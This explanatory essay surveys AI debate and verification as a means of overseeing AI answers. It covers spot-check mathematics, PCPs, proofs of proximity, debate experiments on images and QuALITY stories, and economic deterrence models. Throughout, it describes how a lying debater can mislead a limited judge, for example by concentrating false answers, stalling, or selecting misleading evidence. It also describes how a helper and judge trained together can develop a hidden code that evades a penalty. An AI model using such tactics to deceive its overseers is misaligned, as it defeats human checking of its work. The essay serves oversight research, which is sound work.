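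Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with Lean. The constants in the Lean version differ from those in the paper, and they advise readers to trust the Lean constants where the two disagree. According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version proves that the protocol is correct and counts queries to the oracle, but leaves out other computing time and memory. It also replaces the debaters' shared random draw with outside randomness, so it doesn't have to prove that the debaters can't rig the draw.

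Smaller samples would be enough if debates usually ended in a large disagreement. To tell whether 75% or 25% of people see a flaw in a study, a judge would need to ask only a couple of dozen people. But in two partly written-out honest arguments about physics that Barnes and Christiano examined, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

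### When people are wrong

A larger sample doesn't help if most people misread a clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly, either at random or where errors would do the most damage.

Each wrong verdict may also lead to several mistakes in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards at first and have to learn them from one verdict at a time. It constructs problems that the debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes, say ten, if every verdict is right. If *k* of the verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to 10 × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label giving the answer after each guess, *k* wrong labels lead to only a little more than *k* mistakes. Debaters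 see only who won, so wrong verdicts are harder for them to detect.

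## What spot checks achieve without an opponent

If Bob isn't available, or is a copy of Alice that overlooks everything she overlooks, the judge can still check some of Alice's facts at random.

### How many random checks are enough

If a fraction ε of Alice's facts are wrong, one random check misses them with probability 1 − ε. The chance that *k* independent checks all miss is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is at most e^(−εk). To bring this below some small number δ, it is enough to make

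*k* = ln(1/δ)/ε

checks. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the judge needs about 3/ε checks. An error rate of 1% therefore takes about 300. The total number of facts doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for a billion facts as for a million.

The formula allows the judge to draw the same fact twice. Avoiding repeats helps when errors are very rare. If exactly one of a million facts is false, checking *k* different facts finds it with probability *k*/1,000,000, so the judge needs 950,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

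| False facts among a million | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 2,990 |
| 100 | 29,500 |
| 10 | 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

If Bob knows where one of the false facts is, he can point the judge to it, and one check is enough in every row. This saves the judge 298 checks in the first row and 949,999 in the last.

Alice decides which row applies to the judge. She needs only one lie if her conclusion depends on a single fact, but many if its fractional block sensitivity is low. For example, if she counts 60 of the 90 papers as supporting a statistical method and wrongly concludes that most do, she must have misreported at least 15 of those 60. Without Bob's help, a judge who reads ten of the 60 at random will find a mistake about 96% of the time.

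A judge who rejects Alice after any error will sometimes reject her for an honest mistake. If an honest Alice gets one fact in 1,000 wrong, she loses 26% of the time with 300 checks. The judge could instead make about 475 checks and forgive one error. This would still catch an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, and honest Alice would lose only 8% of the time.

### Spreading one error across a whole proof

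A single mistake is much easier to find if Alice has to write her argument in a form that makes the mistake show up in many places. The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proof"), which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in the early 1990s, guarantees that such a form exists for every problem in NP. The judge reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of the proof, however long it is. A correct proof of a true statement always passes. If the statement is false, anything Alice writes will fail at least half the time, so she has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 independent tests.

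In a simplified version, Alice claims that 1,000 equations about some unknown bits have a common solution. The equations use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, and a typical one is xy + z = 1. Every problem in NP can be written in this form.

The ordinary proof would be a list of the bits. Suppose Alice's list satisfies 999 of the 1,000 equations. A judge who tests one equation at random has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding the failing one. But the judge can also toss a coin for each equation and add together the equations whose coins land heads. The sum fails whenever it includes the failing equation, which is half the time. If several equations fail, the sum still fails exactly half the time, because it fails when it includes an odd number of them.

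To test the sum directly, the judge would have to read nearly all the bits. Alice therefore writes a table with the total for every possible selection of products such as xy, and the judge looks up the one entry that matches the sum. The judge also reads a few more entries to check that the table is genuine. For example, the entries for two random selections should add up to the entry for the two combined.

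For 1,000 unknown bits, this table would have 2⁵⁰⁰⁵⁰⁰ entries. The full theorem therefore uses such tables only for small pieces, as Condon and colleagues' debate protocol does.

The judge can add equations together because they are formal statements, but can't combine "this 8% increase is a reasonable adjustment" and "this study has a clear methodological flaw" into a sum for a lawyer to check. This is why PCPs can fail when there is an oracle. In an extreme case that Barbara and colleagues cite, Fortnow constructed an oracle for which no fixed power of *n* is enough bits for a polynomial-time judge to check proofs for every problem in NP.

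The PCP theorem also requires the judge to read the whole statement being proved, though not the whole proof. If the 1,000 equations described the contents of the contract, the judge would have to read the contract to know what the equations were.

### Reading only part of the facts

*Interactive proofs of proximity* let the judge skip most of the facts too. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson developed the general theory in 2013. Alice sees the whole input, while the judge looks up a small part of it and asks her questions. In return, the judge accepts a weaker guarantee and only has to reject inputs that are *ε-far* from making the claim true, meaning that more than a fraction ε of the input would have to change (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity*, 2023).

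A variation on the halving debate shows what Alice's answers can contribute. Suppose she claims that exactly half of a company's 1,048,576 employees have first-aid training, when 51% do. She splits her count as before, but there is no Bob to challenge a half, so the judge tosses a coin to pick one. After 20 rounds, they reach one employee, whose record the judge checks.

Alice's first count is wrong by 1% of the list. However she divides that count between the two halves of the list, her errors in the halves add up to at least as many people, so the relative error doesn't shrink on average. Each check therefore has at least a 1% chance of ending at a record she has misstated, and a judge who repeats the check 300 times will catch her about 95% of the time. In total, the judge reads 300 records and about 63,000 bits of counts. An ordinary poll would need about 27,000 records to tell 50% from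 51% with the same confidence.

But the guarantee can be very weak. If Alice claims that an even number of employees have the training, changing one record would make her right if she is wrong. A judge who accepted every such claim without looking at any records would satisfy the definition for any ε above one in a million. Similarly, changing one word on page 461 would make Alice right about the supplier's prices.

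The judge could demand a smaller ε, but for nearly any claim, the number of facts the judge must read is at least proportional to 1/ε. Ruling out even one wrong fact among *n* means setting ε to about 1/*n*, so the judge must again read a fixed share of all *n* facts.

Above this minimum, the judge can read more facts to shorten the conversation. The best known general protocol, which Rothblum and Rothblum published in 2020, covers problems that circuits of polynomial size and very small depth can solve (the class NC). If the judge reads *q* of the *n* facts, the conversation takes about *n*/*q* bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million facts, the judge could read 100 and exchange about 10,000 bits with Alice, or read 1,000 and exchange about 1,000. The second option has the smallest total of facts read plus bits exchanged, which is proportional to √*n*.

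Kalai and Rothblum showed in 2015 that this is close to the best possible. If certain strong cryptographic tools exist, there are problems in NC for which no polynomial-time judge can make the product of facts read and bits exchanged much smaller than *n*. According to Wood's *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (2026), a judge that can query the facts in quantum superposition could reduce the sum of the two to about *n*^(2/5). But Wood also proved, without cryptographic assumptions, that for almost all large sets of acceptable inputs this sum must be proportional to *n*, even for a quantum judge with unlimited time. As with debates about arbitrary functions, the savings depend on the question having some structure.

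These results treat all facts as equally important, which is unrealistic for a contract. Aaronson and colleagues let each fact have its own weight and measure distance by total weight. The judge doesn't need to know the weights but must be able to draw facts at random in proportion to them. For errors with a total weight of at least 1/√*n*, the amount of checking required is still about √*n*, so a judge who tends to sample important clauses more often is better protected against errors in them.

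### One AI and many human judgements

So far, the judge has been able to look up facts that already exist. In the review of studies on caffeine and learning, Alice's conclusion depends on human judgements, most of which nobody has made yet. Barbara and colleagues proved that in such cases, without an opponent, the judge may need a number of queries proportional to the length of the computation. When Alice also has to supply a solution, they found that her messages may instead have to be as long as the computation, however many queries the judge makes.

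Chen and colleagues avoid the first limit by assuming the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer can change which questions come up later, but only wrong answers count towards ε.

Suppose the review involves 10,000 judgements and is 1%-robust. In their simplest protocol:

1. The judge chooses a random key for a *hash function*, which turns a long record into a short fingerprint.
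2. Alice carries out the review, predicting what a person would answer to each of the 10,000 questions. She sends the judge a fingerprint of the full record of questions and answers.
3. Alice proves that she knows a record with this fingerprint and that her conclusion follows from it. She uses a protocol that Joe Kilian built on PCPs in 1992. It works here because this step takes the recorded answers as given, so what she has to prove is a formal statement.
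4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, which is 200 in this case. Alice reveals them and shows that they belong to the record behind the fingerprint.
5. A person answers those 200 questions. The judge accepts if every answer matches Alice's.

If more than 1% of Alice's answers are wrong, 200 checks will miss them all at most 13.5% of the time (1/e²), and about 460 checks would lower that to 1%. If 1% or fewer are wrong, her conclusion is correct anyway. A review with a million judgements would need the same number of checks.

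The fingerprint stops Alice from changing her answers after she learns which ones the judge will check. But a fingerprint is shorter than the record, so many records share it. With unlimited computing power, Alice could find two records with the same fingerprint and reveal entries from whichever suited her. The guarantee therefore holds only against an AI with limited computing power.

Chen and colleagues also have protocols that don't need this assumption and use interactive proofs of proximity in place of the fingerprint. If all the questions are known in advance, Alice proves that the entries she reveals contain the right questions, and the judge checks the answers with a person. If later questions depend on earlier answers, Alice first sends *checksums*, summaries that rule out switching between similar records. The judge then works backwards from the last group of questions to the first.

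| Protocol | Questions for a person | Rounds of conversation | Holds against unlimited computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known in advance | About 1/ε | About *D* | Yes |
| Robust, *d* levels of questions | About *d*/ε | About *dD* | Yes |
| Robust, with a fingerprint | About 1/ε | A fixed number | No |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | Logarithmic in the input size | No |

*D* is the depth of the circuit, and the table leaves out logarithmic factors and the increase needed for extra certainty. The conversation is also much longer in the first two rows. With a million judgements, ε = 1% and a depth of 20, that conversation takes at least on the order of 200,000 bits.

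How many real tasks are robust enough? Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a conclusion that a few wrong answers could overturn isn't worth much. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

Repeating each question protects against occasional human mistakes but does little to stop a lying AI. Suppose a conclusion requires 1,000 judgements to go the same way, and one of them doesn't. The judge needs 950 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it. If the record instead has five answers to each question, Alice can change the majority on one question by falsifying three answers. The judge then needs about 3,160 checks for the same chance of finding one of the three false answers among 5,000. Repetition makes the lie harder to find because Alice can concentrate her false answers on one question.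 To make the conclusion robust, Alice would need separate lines of evidence instead of repeated answers.

### One query for an algebraic oracle

The last row of the table doesn't require robustness. It applies when the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, which lets the judge spread an error out as in a PCP.

Alice encodes her questions as a polynomial G, where G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. She encodes the answers as a second polynomial, F. She commits to both and proves that her conclusion follows from them. The judge then picks a random number *u* and asks the oracle whether F(*u*) is the right answer to G(*u*).

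If even one of Alice's answers is false, F differs from the true polynomial. For a million questions and an oracle of degree 10, the two agree at no more than ten million points. Under a typical security setting, the judge picks *u* from at least 2¹²⁸ possibilities, so Alice has almost no chance of avoiding detection. She could still cheat by breaking the commitments, so this result also assumes that her computing power is limited and that a standard lattice problem is hard.

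*u* almost never corresponds to a real question, but the oracle must still answer it. A formula could do this, but a lawyer couldn't. Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind. But answering the judge's single query could take a lot of work, because the value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database, and someone the judge trusts has to process them all.

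### One check as a deterrent

These protocols are designed to catch Alice whenever she lies. Economists have studied a less demanding goal, making sure she gains nothing by lying.

*Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) considers a job candidate with several skills and an employer who can test only one. The candidate wants his total skill to look as high as possible. If the employer picks the test in advance, the candidate can exaggerate his other skills. But an employer who picks at random, with the right probabilities, can learn every skill from a single test.

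Suppose the candidate would score 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding. The employer asks him what share of his total skill is in maths, and gives him the maths test with that probability, otherwise the coding test. If he truthfully says 75%, the employer can work out both scores from either test. A maths score of 0.6 implies a coding score of 0.2, and vice versa, for a total of 0.8.

If he says 50% instead, he takes each test half the time. After the maths test, the employer credits him with 0.6 for each skill, or 1.2 in total. After the coding test, he gets 0.2 for each, or 0.4 in total. The average is 0.8, the same as for telling the truth. A candidate who dislikes risk would strictly prefer to be honest.

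One check can also cover many more facts. Suppose a candidate has 99 of 100 equally valuable skills but claims all 100. The employer gives one point per claimed skill, then tests one at random and gives him nothing if he fails. Lying earns him 100 points 99% of the time, for an average of 99, the same as he would get by being honest. A single test therefore removes his incentive to lie, even though a 95% chance of catching him would take 95 tests.

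This depends on how the skills combine. If the candidate is worthless unless he has all 100 skills, he gains nothing by admitting that he lacks one, and the same lie succeeds 99% of the time. Carroll and Egorov prove that one check can reveal everything when having the other skills doesn't make any skill more valuable. One check can't do this when the skills are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. A chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is an extreme example, because the steps are worthless unless all of them are right.

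The employer also has to be able to give the candidate larger or smaller rewards, while the judge in a debate has only two verdicts. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study the two-verdict case in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*. In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire a worker only if he did well in both of his last two jobs, but has time to interview only one of his previous employers.

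Three workers each claim to have done well in two jobs. One did well in both, one only in the first, and one only in the second. The employer can check only one job per worker. If she rejects the claim outright, she turns away the worker who did well in both. If she checks one job, she hires the worker who did well only in that job. Whatever rule she uses, the probabilities of a wrong decision about these three workers therefore add up to at least 1. Tossing a coin to choose which job to check only splits the errors between the two weaker workers, each of whom is hired half the time.

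A listener can do better by letting the speaker choose which evidence to show than by checking at random. Suppose a speaker has two scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the listener should accept if they add up to at least 1. A listener who checks one score at random and accepts if the speaker reported it correctly is wrong a quarter of the time. A listener who lets the speaker show one score and accepts if it is at least ⅔ is wrong a sixth of the time, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better.

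In another example, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Suppose each witness is equally likely to give any of ten accounts. If the judge chooses a witness at random, the decision is wrong 5% of the time, compared with 9% under the best rule without randomness. The judge can't tell from one testimony alone whether the two agree, so it helps if the lawyer can't predict which witness the judge will investigate.

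For any problem with two facts and one check, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. If the speaker deserves to win less than a third of the time, the listener can reject every request. Otherwise, speakers who deserve to lose make up at most two-thirds of cases, and checking one of the two facts at random catches at least half of them.

*Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who addresses a public that can pay to verify the message. When checks become cheaper in this model, the sender's best response is to release less information.

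### What Bob adds

An opponent is most valuable when a conclusion is fragile, because random checks, robust protocols and deterrence all work poorly in that case. Even an opponent who finds a single false fact among a million only 10% of the time is as useful as 100,000 random checks.

When relying on Bob, however, the judge has to assume that he can recognise the error and will report it. His 10% might also be an average over errors he always finds and errors he never finds, and running the debate again won't help with the second kind. The chance that a random check lands on an error doesn't depend on what either debater understands, although the person making the check still has to recognise the error.

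The judge can use both methods at once. With an access budget of 300 facts, the judge could check the one Bob points to and draw the other 299 at random. If Bob misses a rare error, the judge probably will too. But if Bob consistently misses a kind of error that affects 1% of Alice's facts, the random checks will find at least one of those errors about 95% of the time.

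## Experiments in which the judge sees a few pixels

The protocols so far depend on Alice making statements that the judge can test. In the first debate experiments, two AI debaters who could see a whole image took turns revealing small parts of it to the judge, and they made almost no statements.

### Debating with facts alone

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, introduced a model that fits these experiments, the *feature debate*. It works as follows:

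- The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. In an image, the features are the pixels.
- The question asks for some quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the features, such as whether a claim is true (1) or false (0).
- Alice and Bob see all the features. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*.
- The judge starts with accurate probabilities for every possible world, updates them on what the debaters reveal, and arrives at an estimate. Alice's score is the distance from Bob's answer to that estimate, minus the distance from her own.

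The debaters can't lie about a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it. But the judge doesn't take into account that the debaters chose which features to reveal.

If an honest debater may reveal *N* features and the answer depends on no more than *N*, she can reveal them all and the debate gives the right answer. If the answer depends on *N* + 1, the debate can fail badly. Suppose a machine is safe only if all four of its parts work, and the judge thinks each part is as likely to work as not. All four work, but Alice may reveal only three facts, so she shows three working parts. Bob reveals nothing relevant. The judge's estimate that the machine is safe rises from 1/16 to only 1/2. If the judge had given each part a 1% chance of working, the estimate would end at 1%, even though the machine is safe.

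If a part is broken, Bob can bring the estimate to zero by showing that one fact, however many parts the machine has.

A shrewder judge would infer from Bob's talk of paint that every part works, just as Alice's refusal to lift the cup was a sign of tails. The judge in a feature debate doesn't reason this way, so the failures that Kovařík and Carey describe happen because the judge treats selected evidence as if it were random.

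The debaters in this model also can't make larger claims. If the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's estimate stays at 50% until a debater reveals the last feature. Yet a judge needed only a few bits to answer this question when Alice could write out a computation and Bob could point to an error in it. Kovařík and Carey expect larger claims to be critical to the success of debate.

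### When the first few facts mislead

More facts can also make the verdict worse. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a used car is sound, and each fact is independent evidence that multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Ten facts each double the odds that the car is sound, and two each divide them by eight. Starting from even odds, all twelve facts together give odds of 2¹⁰/8², or 16 to 1, that it is sound.

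Both debaters show their strongest facts first. Bob runs out after two and fills his remaining turns with irrelevant ones.

| Facts shown by each debater | Odds that the car is sound | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

A judge allowed to see four facts does far worse here than one who sees nothing, and it takes twelve facts to get back to even odds. In general, the judge's error in log odds is the difference between the two sides' unshown evidence.

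Bob can make this worse by stalling. He shows the judge a recall notice for the car, and Alice has to use a turn to show the certificate proving that a garage did the repair. If each of Bob's facts takes several of hers to explain away, she may run out of turns before she makes her own case.

A confident judge can still be unreliable. Suppose a judge must decide whether an odd number of ten warning lights are on. The judge thinks each light has a 1% chance of being on, but all ten are. As the debaters reveal the lights one at a time, the judge's estimate of the probability that the number is odd goes from 9% to 92%, then to 7%, then to 93%, so whoever reveals the last fact wins.

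This suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the truth. If Alice and Bob repeat the debate in the opposite order and the estimate moves a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. Kovařík and Carey show that if the estimate moves by δ under best play, the debate can be wrong by at least δ/2.

The error does shrink quickly when most features matter little. Suppose each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, and the *i*-th feature can change the answer by at most 1/2ⁱ. An honest debater can then work through the digits in order of importance. After *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns each, the error is at most

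(*n* + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹,

which is 0.5 after three turns each, about 0.19 after ten and about 0.006 after 55. Kovařík and Carey give a simpler bound of 1/2^⌊√*N*⌋ for *N* turns each (⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root rounded down). The last step of their proof contains a slip, so this is too optimistic for short debates. With one turn each, it promises an error of at most 0.5 when 0.75 is possible. It does hold for long debates.

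### Recognising digits from four or six pixels

The 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. In OpenAI's account, the full image stands for information beyond human scale, and each pixel for a point in a discussion.

The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few non-black pixels drawn at random. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. In the debate, an honest debater and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The judge chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. The debaters chose each move by searching through possible continuations and using the judge's network to predict its verdict, and they didn't learn from experience.

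The honest debater got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies. If the pixels stayed the same against every lie, beating all nine would mean that the judge ranked the right digit first out of ten. It is therefore reasonable to compare debate with random pixels. The honest debater's advantage is that it can pick the pixels, including different ones against each lie.

| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change digit | Errors removed | Debate, liar commits to a digit | Errors removed |
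|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 22% | 85.2% | 71% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 37% | 88.9% | 73% |

If the liar doesn't have to commit to a digit in advance, it wins when the judge favours any wrong digit, so it can wait to see which one fits the pixels best. When the judge saw four pixels, forcing the liar to commit raised the judge's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. Going from four pixels to six raised accuracy by 3.7 points with a commitment and 14.7 points without one.

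Commitment also made the order of play matter less. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. With a commitment, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%. The debates with a commitment did much better on Kovařík and Carey's test.

The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. To prove that a digit isn't an 8, an honest debater would want to show a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

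Two pixel budgets are too few to show how accuracy changes as the judge sees more pixels. Accuracy might level off just above 89% or keep rising with each pixel, and either would fit the two results. The judges' training also differed. Irving and colleagues trained a separate judge for each budget, with 50,000 rounds of training for the four-pixel judge and 30,000 for the six-pixel judge. They compared debate only with random pixels, so the results don't show how much the opponent contributed. A single debater choosing all the pixels might have done just as well.

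### Four cells out of 36

A follow-up experiment in August 2026 made that comparison using images of digits (MNIST), clothes (FashionMNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The experimenters also created a "whitened" version of each set, removing the simple statistical differences between classes so that a linear classifier would do no better than chance. They divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four.

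In consultancy, Alice named whichever class she could make most convincing and chose all four cells. In debate, she named a class and chose two cells, and Bob chose two to make the judge doubt her. Alice and Bob could both search every possible move and knew exactly how the judge would respond.

The judge had learned from random cells and didn't adapt to the debaters. In the table, "Alice's answer" is how often she names the correct class when she plays as well as possible. The debate column is for the version in which the debaters take turns, one cell at a time.

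| Images | Judge, 4 random cells | Judge, 4 best cells | Alice's answer, random cells | Alice's answer, consultancy | Alice's answer, debate | Classifier, full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 99.2% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0% | 99.7% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothes | 66.7% | 90.5% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothes, whitened | 55.6% | 96.8% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
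| Animals and vehicles | 39.3% | 70.2% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Animals and vehicles, whitened | 31.0% | 67.4% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

Four cells can give the judge enough evidence. If a helper picks the cells that best support a full-image classifier's answer, the judge comes within about two points of that classifier on every set. But Alice wants the judge to rate her class highly, and she can choose four cells in 58,905 ways. Even if only one in a thousand of these misled the judge, she could choose from about 59 that do.

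In the random-cells column, Alice is right 93.5% of the time on digits, although the judge is right only 60.6% of the time. She has to name a class before the cells are drawn at random, so her best choice is the class that would score highest on average over all possible draws. The judge still sees only four cells at a time, but a lucky draw for a wrong class no longer helps Alice.

The experimenters varied how hard Alice and Bob optimised by making them choose at random from their best few options, their best few hundred, and so on. The harder Alice optimised in consultancy, the less accurate her answers became. The total fall ranged from 3.1 points on the ordinary digits to 22.8 on the whitened ones. Accuracy fell much less in debate. When both sides played perfectly, debate was 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate than consultancy.

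Debate had little advantage over random cells, however. With perfect play, it was between 4.0 points worse and 1.8 points better. Even at the playing strength where debate did best, with Alice and Bob equally strong, it was only 0.4 to 2.9 points better. So Bob seems to have helped mainly by stopping Alice from finding the rare combinations that fool the judge, and random selection avoided those about as well.

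Debate also looks weaker if we score the judge's own top choice instead of Alice's answer. With each protocol at its best strength, consultancy beat debate on four of the six sets. In debate, Bob uses half of a very small budget of cells to make Alice's class look doubtful, which keeps her honest but leaves the judge with less evidence for picking the right class.

### Training the judge on selected evidence

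The experimenters then trained judges on the cells that each protocol produced, using each image's correct label. These judges could learn that somebody had chosen the evidence and how they had chosen it. They also saw which class Alice had named.

| Protocol | Judge's accuracy, digits | Judge's accuracy, whitened clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, each reveals two cells at once | 93.3–94.1% | 75.3–76.1% |
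| Debate, one cell at a time | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |

The ranges cover three scoring rules for Bob. Consultancy roughly tied with debate when each debater revealed both cells together, but clearly beat it when the debaters alternated. The experimenters had no good explanation for this. One possible reason is that the debaters considered only six candidate cells per turn in the alternating version, to save computing time.

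On whitened clothes, consultancy accuracy rose from 50.6% with the untrained judge to 75.5% with a trained one. Part of that gain may come from a weaker Alice, who now searched 1,296 combinations per image instead of all 58,905. But a separate run suggests that training the judge also changes the effect of optimisation. Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.6% when Alice could search 1,296 combinations instead of 324, whereas more searching had made her answers worse with the untrained judge.

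The trained judges had mostly learned to believe Alice, but they penalized her when the revealed cells contradicted her claim. That penalty gave her a reason to name the right class. Once the experimenters hid her claim, it mattered whether the judge knew who had revealed each cell. On digits, under the rule that Bob attacks Alice's class, the judge's accuracy was 92.3% when it knew and 87.0% when it didn't.

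The scoring rule could also make the evidence much less useful. Under one rule, Bob named a class right after Alice and could choose the same one. If her class was strong, he copied it, and then neither had any reason to reveal useful cells. With Alice's claim hidden, the judge's accuracy on digits fell to about 58%, roughly the same as with random cells. Having Bob name his class only after all the cells were visible largely fixed this.

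A high score from a trained judge doesn't prove that the evidence supports the answer. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* how a judge and a helper who train together can develop a code. Suppose pictures of boats and pictures of islands all contain both sea and sky. If the helper shows a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, the judge can classify every picture correctly without seeing a boat.

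They produced such a code with census data. The judge learned to accept only men for a job, and the helper could show it one fact about each person but was penalized for showing their sex. The helper showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women. They then added an adversary who also sent facts, and did not tell the judge who had sent each one. The judge could no longer rely on the code, because the adversary could send "education" for a woman. The helper went back to showing people's sex, and when the penalty was high enough to prevent that, accuracy fell to 45%.

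When the judge sees both sides' evidence together, as in a debate, an adversary can't always break the code. Wäldchen and colleagues give what is essentially this counterexample. Each item is a pair of neighbouring numbers, such as 3 and 4, and the question is whether the smaller one is odd. The judge learns nothing about the answer from the 3 alone, because the pair could be 2 and 3. But if the honest debater always shows the smaller number, the judge can assume that 3 is the smaller. If the opponent shows the 4, the judge has the whole pair. The verdict is always right, but it depends on a convention about which number to show.

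The method gives a measurable guarantee that the helper's evidence is informative, provided that the judge considers each side's evidence separately. On digits, the guaranteed informativeness was close to the measured informativeness when the helper could show many pixels, but it dropped sharply when the helper could show very few. One reason was that, with so few pixels, the judge tended to give up on identifying one of the two digits it had to tell apart.

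Training the judge on selected evidence also requires knowing the correct answers. In 2018, Irving and colleagues decided against training the judge and debaters together because debate should work on questions where nobody knows the truth in advance. The 2026 experimenters accept that their training isn't a realistic protocol. They used it to test whether debate helps a judge who already understands the game, and found that it didn't on these images.

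### How much an extra pixel is worth

The 2026 experiment always used four cells. The experimenters suggest giving Alice three cells and Bob one, but they didn't test this. The only direct evidence on the effect of changing the number of pixels therefore comes from the 2018 comparison of four and six pixels, where the two extra pixels added at most 15 points.

The choice of cells can matter far more than their number. On whitened images of clothes, the same untrained judge was right 51% of the time when a consultant chose the four cells, 56% when they were chosen at random, and 97% when someone chose them to support the right answer. A developer may gain more by training the judge or changing who picks the evidence than by revealing another cell or two.

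Images are an unusually easy case, though, because a random part of a handwritten 7 usually looks more like part of a 7 than of anything else. Random cells therefore favour the correct answer on average, whereas random pages of the 500-page contract would favour Alice, because almost none mention the exception on page 461.

The debaters in these experiments also couldn't explain what a pixel meant. The 2026 experiments relaxed this limit slightly by letting the agents attach one bit of their own to each cell. The agents mostly used the bits to repeat the class Alice had already named, and accuracy barely changed.

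Debating in ordinary language may help the judge much more than only revealing pixels. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They can talk to the judge and draw rectangles on a blank canvas, but each may reveal only one pixel. For example, Alice might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would continue above and below the rectangle, so Bob has to say what colour those places are. Each answer commits him to more claims about the picture, until he makes one that a single pixel can disprove.

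Neither debater usually needs to reveal a pixel early. If Alice states a pixel's colour and Bob doesn't challenge her, the judge can take the claim as true, because Bob could have won by revealing the pixel if she had lied. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew how to play, and the honest player usually won.

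## Experiments in which the judge sees verified quotes from a hidden text

Between 2022 and 2024, most debate experiments used short stories instead of images. In the usual version, Alice and Bob read a science fiction story of about 5,000 words and argue for opposing answers to a question about it. The judge hasn't read the story and sees only what Alice and Bob write, including quotes that a program has verified.

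### The story, the question and the quote limit

The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Experimenters keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Most experimenters use only hard questions, which the majority of readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. General knowledge rarely helps because the stories are fiction. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges started with 45% to 55% confidence in each answer 91% of the time.

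A genuine quote can be used to support both a right and a wrong answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reproduces two writers' arguments about a story in which an alien ship has trapped a group of people. The question asks what the ship's main concern is. One writer argued, correctly, that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The other argued that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer with the wrong answer claimed that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

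The other writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quote can prove this, but a single quote could disprove it.

Quotes are debater-shown evidence, because Alice and Bob choose them and the judge has to weigh them. They can also serve as an opponent-directed check. If Alice says there are no bounty hunters in the story and Bob doesn't quote a passage that mentions one, the judge has some reason to believe her, though how much depends on how well Bob has searched.

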